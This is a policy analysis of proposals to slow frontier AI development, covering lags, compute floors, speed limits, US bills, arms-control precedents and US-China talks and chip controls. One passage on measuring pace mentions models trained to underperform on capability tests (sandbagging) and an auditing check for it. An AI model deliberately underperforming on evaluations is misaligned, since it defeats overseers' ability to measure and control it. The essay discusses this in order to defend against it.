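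Under a nine-month lag, auditors would have to decide which uses of a newer model count as AI research. The group would like to exempt safety research and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to oppose a lag than other limits, because they think it would barely slow anything.

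For the risk cap, the regulator would average risk estimates from several outside assessors with employee-level access. Unlike a compute floor, a cap would reward a company for switching to safer but less efficient methods, or for withdrawing a model that misbehaved. But the estimates would depend on judgement, so companies would press the assessors for low ones, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A compute floor is harder to abuse because it is the same for every company and auditors can check it against records.

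### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's November proposal includes a speed limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is a shorter version of the lag. It would also require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

The total delay from a waiting period depends on how many model generations it applies to. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly, and finds Anthropic's voluntary 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If each generation depended on help from the one before, six waits would add at most 12 weeks at 14 days each, 12 to 18 months at 60 to 90 days, and four and a half years at nine months. The real delay would be shorter because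 researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

### Bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the pace of AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (WLRN, 2026) describes two narrower proposals that also relate to pace.

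| Proposal | Main sponsors | Effect on pace | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Regulator could require limits on growth in capabilities or on inputs | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Companies need approval to release advanced models | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | No binding federal safety standards | Put forward without its original Republican co-leader |
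| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Companies must be able to shut their systems down | Introduced in July |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban on development and deployment | Announced in September |

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on 19 November that includes civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft text was released on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

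The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or to limits on what goes into developing frontier models. The office could also require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The office might not use these powers to set a common rule, and if each company could propose its own bound, the most ambitious company would still have an advantage.

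The SAFE AI Act would make emergency orders available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The entire takeoff period in the AI Futures Project's worked example also lasts 18 months.

A rule that requires approval before release, like the MONITOR Act's, would not by itself stop a company from racing internally. It could even widen the gap between the company's unreleased and public models.

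Democrats won a 56–44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 seats in the House in November's elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January. Trump dismissed the September calls for a slowdown and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republican votes in the Senate, even if every Democrat agreed. Crowell & Moring sees some openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

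### The case against pacing laws

Ferguson's worry about moats applies to legislation as well as to exemptions, since large companies can help write the rules. CNA reported that Anthropic was quietly promoting its own bill in October. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. It would also have overridden some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the bill was reasonable but weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. By the end of November, Amodei wanted a speed limit. He also wrote, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that states should be free to go further in most areas.

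However, a speed limit that applies only to models that advance the frontier is unlikely to protect the leading companies from competition, because it holds them back while smaller companies catch up. The objection that regulation favours large companies is stronger against audits and licences, because their fixed costs are a greater burden for a small company than for a large one.

Delay would also hurt the public, which would wait longer for better models and for any medicine or science they made possible. The subscribers make a narrow version of this argument in their lawsuit, and Trump has said that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry. Compute floors would address part of this objection by reserving 70 percent of compute for customers, compared with the 45 percent Gan assumes at full speed. Companies could then sell more use of existing models while the next ones took longer.

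In Gan's model, another month of delay for everyone is worthwhile if it cuts cumulative hazard by more than 0.25 percent. Someone who expected AI to cure major diseases soon might set that threshold at 1 percent, and would want a shorter slowdown.

Regulators may also be unable to measure pace well enough to enforce a limit on it, as METR's wide range for Anthropic's speed-up suggests. The AI Futures Project proposes combining many tests into one index and keeping some private. A company might train its models to do badly on the tests, but auditors could check for this by giving a model extra training on research tasks and seeing whether its scores jumped.

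Limits on compute or on the age of research models avoid much of this difficulty, and the SAFE AI Act draft would allow limits on inputs. But better algorithms produce more capability from the same compute, so regulators would still have to measure capability to know when to tighten a compute limit. A rough measurement would be enough for that, though not for proving in court that a company had gone too fast.

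## What states have done, in AI and in earlier arms control

American law cannot slow Chinese companies, so a slowdown longer than the American lead needs an agreement between states. Rival states have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before. How well those agreements held depended largely on how easily others could detect a breach and how much a state could gain from one.

### Battleships, 1922

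In the Washington Naval Treaty, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building almost all new battleships for ten years. They capped any later ship at 35,000 tons and each fleet's total tonnage at 525,000 for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 for France and Italy. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American total, and in return the United States and Britain promised not to build new bases in most of their western Pacific possessions.

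The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed any, because a battleship took three years or more to build in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could watch. That gave a rival time to start building its own. Small violations were easier to hide, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their 10,000-ton limit, but the extra weight gave their navies little advantage.

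Navies competed instead in what the treaty did not limit. It capped the size of a cruiser but not the number, and navies raced to build cruisers until the three largest capped their cruiser fleets in 1930. An AI agreement that capped only the size of training runs could similarly push companies towards better algorithms.

Japan came to resent its smaller share. It asked for parity, the others refused, and in 1934 it gave the two years' notice the treaty required for withdrawal. Within a year of the limits lapsing, Japan began building the *Yamato*, nearly twice the treaty size, and hid it so well that the United States still underestimated the ship during the war. The battleship limits had held for about 14 years and ended because Japan openly rejected them.

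### The test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the United States and Britain to do the same. Both kept testing through the summer, then offered to stop for a year from 31 October while the three countries negotiated a treaty in Geneva. After two last Soviet tests in early November, none of the three tested for almost three years. They had no treaty, but each held back while the others did, as in the repeated games.

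Large atmospheric nuclear tests were easy to detect from thousands of kilometres away. Small underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the Geneva talks stalled largely over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow. Nobody could reliably detect preparations for a new series of tests.

The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and began the next day. It carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. It is debatable whether this breached the moratorium, because Eisenhower had let the formal American commitment lapse at the end of 1959, and France, an American ally, had been testing since 1960.

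After the Soviet Union left the testing moratorium, the United States resumed underground tests within two weeks but did not start atmospheric tests until April 1962. Unlike the Soviet Union, it had not prepared to resume testing, so it fell months behind even though it detected the Soviet tests immediately. The same could happen in a pause on AI if one side let its research teams disperse. In Gan's model, even a short delay in restarting makes the agreement end months sooner.

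Kennedy said in 1962 that the United States would never again offer a moratorium on nuclear tests without inspection. The 1963 treaty avoided the need for inspections by banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from outside, but not tests underground.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

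The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the Soviet government blamed on tainted meat. American officials doubted this but could not prove otherwise. The best evidence came a decade later from a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected to Britain, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

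The Soviet Union probably gained less from its biological weapons programme than the programme's size suggests, because such weapons are unreliable and its rivals could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because it saw little military use for them. It could accept an agreement that nobody could verify because a violation would do it fairly little harm, but few governments would expect so little harm from a violation of an agreement on superintelligence.

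The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force and has more than 180 members, but it has no inspections. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, arguing that it would fail to detect cheating while exposing American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

### Missiles and warheads

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The total ban made compliance easier to check, because even one missile of a banned type was a breach. American inspectors lived outside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk and could X-ray what left it. Soviet inspectors had a similar post in Utah.

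The START treaties capped long-range weapons instead of banning them. START I, signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, and New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. The two sides did much of the counting by satellite, and under New START each could also make up to 18 inspections a year. The host country could cover its warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

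Each side had thousands of warheads, so a few dozen hidden missiles would have changed very little. In the two-by-two game, the payoff from cheating (T) was barely above the payoff from mutual restraint (C), and modest inspection was enough. Amodei's comparison between these caps and a speed limit on AI is weakest on this point, because a secret lead in AI might grow by itself, whereas 50 secret missiles would not help a country build the next 500 faster.

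The INF Treaty and New START both ended after relations between the United States and Russia had broken down. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, and left the treaty in 2019. American officials also pointed out that China, which had never joined, had built many missiles of the kind it banned. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

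### Ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the closest precedent for a treaty that limits private companies. It required governments to cut production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Later amendments phased out CFCs.

Members of the Montreal Protocol could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later could not sell to them either. A country that stayed out could go on making the chemicals but had a shrinking market for them. Once enough countries had joined, staying out was worse than joining, which turned a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. Members also set up a fund to pay poorer countries' costs of complying. Every UN member state eventually joined.

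Scientists can detect large breaches of the Montreal Protocol by measuring gases in the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a year later another group traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell again. The protocol could tolerate a six-year delay in detection because the ozone layer recovers over decades and the illegal factories gained only some extra profit, but a pacing agreement could not survive such a delay.

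### Why such agreements are rare

These five cases are exceptions, since most arms races have run without any agreement. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is because proving compliance can itself endanger a state, and their explanation fits the five cases fairly well.

Verifying an arms agreement can expose a state's secrets. This was hardly a problem for battleships and atmospheric nuclear tests, because rivals could observe them without entering secret sites. The missile treaties limited the exposure through narrow procedures, such as covering warheads during inspections. The problem was severe for biological weapons, because the same laboratory can make vaccines or weapons, and an inspector has to see nearly everything to tell which it is making.

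Like biology, AI is dual-use. The same chips and often the same models serve hospitals, armies and AI researchers. Dual use also makes restraint more expensive, because a country that idles its data centres loses revenue, whereas navies saved money by scrapping battleships.

Governments owned the battleships and missiles they gave up, whereas private companies develop nearly all frontier AI. The American government would have to bind several of these companies by law before it could promise China restraint. The Montreal Protocol shows that governments can regulate private companies to meet an international commitment, but the chemical companies could sell substitutes for the products they gave up. AI companies have no such substitute for a better model.

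AI also changes much faster than the weapons covered by earlier treaties. The naval treaty's definition of a battleship was still usable after 14 years, while a limit on training compute could be out of date in two. Deleting a model is easier to reverse than dismantling a missile, because anyone who kept a copy can restore it in minutes. The main exception is AI chips, which inspectors can count.

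Gan is somewhat more hopeful, because rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and have a lot at stake together. A pause between the United States and China would meet both conditions, but the test moratorium also met them and lasted less than three years.

### Trump's rejection of a slowdown

President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay within a day. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). On 24 September, hours before Xi Jinping arrived at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026) reports that Xi called in his opening remarks for AI to stay under human control, which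 is compatible with developing it at full speed.

After the summit, Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that its lead was at least a year, perhaps a year and a half (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The AI Futures Project's August estimate was much shorter, at four to eight months.

A country that expects to win the race has less to gain from an agreement that splits control evenly. Suppose, using Gan's payoffs, that the United States expects 80 percent of the control after a race but only half under an agreement. A race is then worth 1.72 to it instead of 1.0, and the agreement adds 0.78 instead of 1.5. Even a country certain of winning everything would gain 0.3 from the agreement, because the race still carries a 40 percent risk of catastrophe. So confidence in the American lead can't by itself explain Trump's position. He must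 also think the danger is much smaller, and he has said so.

### China's response to Amodei

In his essay, Amodei called for both cooperation with China and measures against it. According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), he urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. He also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world. A few days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" copying of American models.

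The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was milder, saying that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt AI governance and that all parties should work together.

Both responses object to a limit that would leave China permanently behind, much as Japan objected to its share of battleships, but neither rejects limits on pace in principle. Their objection is a problem for Amodei's plan, which relies on the American lead to make a slowdown safe. Chinese officials would also find it harder to support pacing in public, now that the idea comes with an American company's request for tougher chip controls.

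### The September dialogue

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade negotiations, nevertheless held the first session of an AI dialogue during trade talks between 20 and 23 September, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

The official accounts of this dialogue match closely, and neither mentions the speed of AI development. China's list of eight outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. It says the countries will exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), says almost the same but uses Trump's preferred term,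 "super intelligence".

The incident channel needs more work before it can be very useful. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to trigger the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

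A channel of this kind makes a race a little safer, which slightly reduces the gain from ending it. If it lowered the risk in Gan's race from 40 to 35 percent and changed nothing else, the advantage of an agreement over a race would fall from 1.5 to 1.35. That loss is small compared with the benefit of avoiding an accidental conflict. The channel could also build trust, which matters a lot if the two countries are in a stag hunt. But it carries only what each side chooses to report, so it would not expose a breakout.

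Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks these results may already be near the limit of what the U.S.-China relationship allows. He argues that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks about cooperation.

In early November, Bessent described a more ambitious agenda, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Of the measures under discussion, this exchange could help a pacing agreement the most. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment cooperated when they knew where the danger began, and shared tests are a way for two governments to learn where it begins in AI.

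### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, although he had earlier insisted that regulation would help China win. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would work.

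Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays China's official readout of the meeting. The White House had not released its own a day later, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The American account comes from what Trump and Bessent told journalists.

| Subject | American officials | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "Joint guardrails" to come | More communication and coordination on AI's safety risks |
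| Human control | A person must be involved in any major military operation | AI must always remain under human control |
| Chips | Only older ones for China, Trump said afterwards | Not mentioned |

The military understanding is the most specific of these. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

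Biden and Xi had already made a narrower promise in November 2024, when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Both promises are easy to keep, because military leaders don't want to hand over command anyway, but would be very hard to verify. They reduce one danger of a race but don't slow the race itself.

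Trump's change of tone matters more than these terms. In September he saw nothing to negotiate, and in November he said AI might be "too super". If he means it, he now sees more risk in AI and more value in an agreement. But at the same summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### American chip controls

While the two governments talked about safety, the United States both tightened and loosened its chip controls. It loosened them in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for exports of certain chips to China with case-by-case review. Nvidia's H200 is now the best chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence. Trump has suggested that the better Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they are no longer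 the most advanced.

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but they appeared to be free to rent them abroad, and data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew to meet the demand, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes.

The November 2026 rule targets that practice. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of processing performance. That is the combined maximum performance of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre has already installed, if it starts renting them to such companies. Exporters generally also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,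 Thailand and Brazil.

The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was outside its export regulations.

The timing also undercut the talks. The government released the rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. The Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it to write the rule, so Bessent's department was behind both the chip rule and the AI dialogue. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected and that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Washington has now adopted one of the measures against China that Amodei asked for, but it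 still refuses to slow its own companies.

### Do chip controls help or hinder an agreement?

Amodei and Bessent both want to preserve the American lead, but only Amodei wants to use part of it for a slowdown. Gan's model partly supports Amodei's reasoning. Slowing the follower's own research gives the leader more time to respond to a breakout. Compute in the model doubles every six months, so halving China's chips would set its research capacity back six months, and the agreement that lasted until month 18.9 would instead last until about month 25.

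But chip controls also affect how much control China expects to have, and a smaller expected share for the follower shortens the agreement. If chip controls lead both countries to expect China to have 45 percent of the control instead of half, with or without an agreement, cooperation would end around month 17, earlier than without chip controls. On these numbers, the extra six months are lost once China's expected share falls below about 46.5 percent. Chip controls that work well enough to protect the lead could easily reduce it that far.

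Verification involves a similar trade-off. The November rule makes exporters keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers' ownership (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). These records would help inspectors trace Chinese use of American chips. But Chinese commentators told Asia Times (2026) that more controls would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent says that China is already ordering few H200s while it builds its own chips, though he thinks it is many years behind. American suppliers can't count the chips China makes for itself, so controls could lengthen the response window now but make a breakout harder to detect later.

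Whether Beijing sees the American chip controls as containment probably depends on what would end them. Under the Montreal Protocol, a country could escape the trade restrictions by joining. China has no comparable agreement it could sign to lift the chip controls, and Trump's suggestion about Blackwell depends on the age of the chips, not on China's conduct. If the United States offered to relax the controls in exchange for inspections and a shared limit on pace, China would have a reason to join an agreement. But it would then have more chips to use in a breakout, so the inspections would have to be working before the chips arrived.
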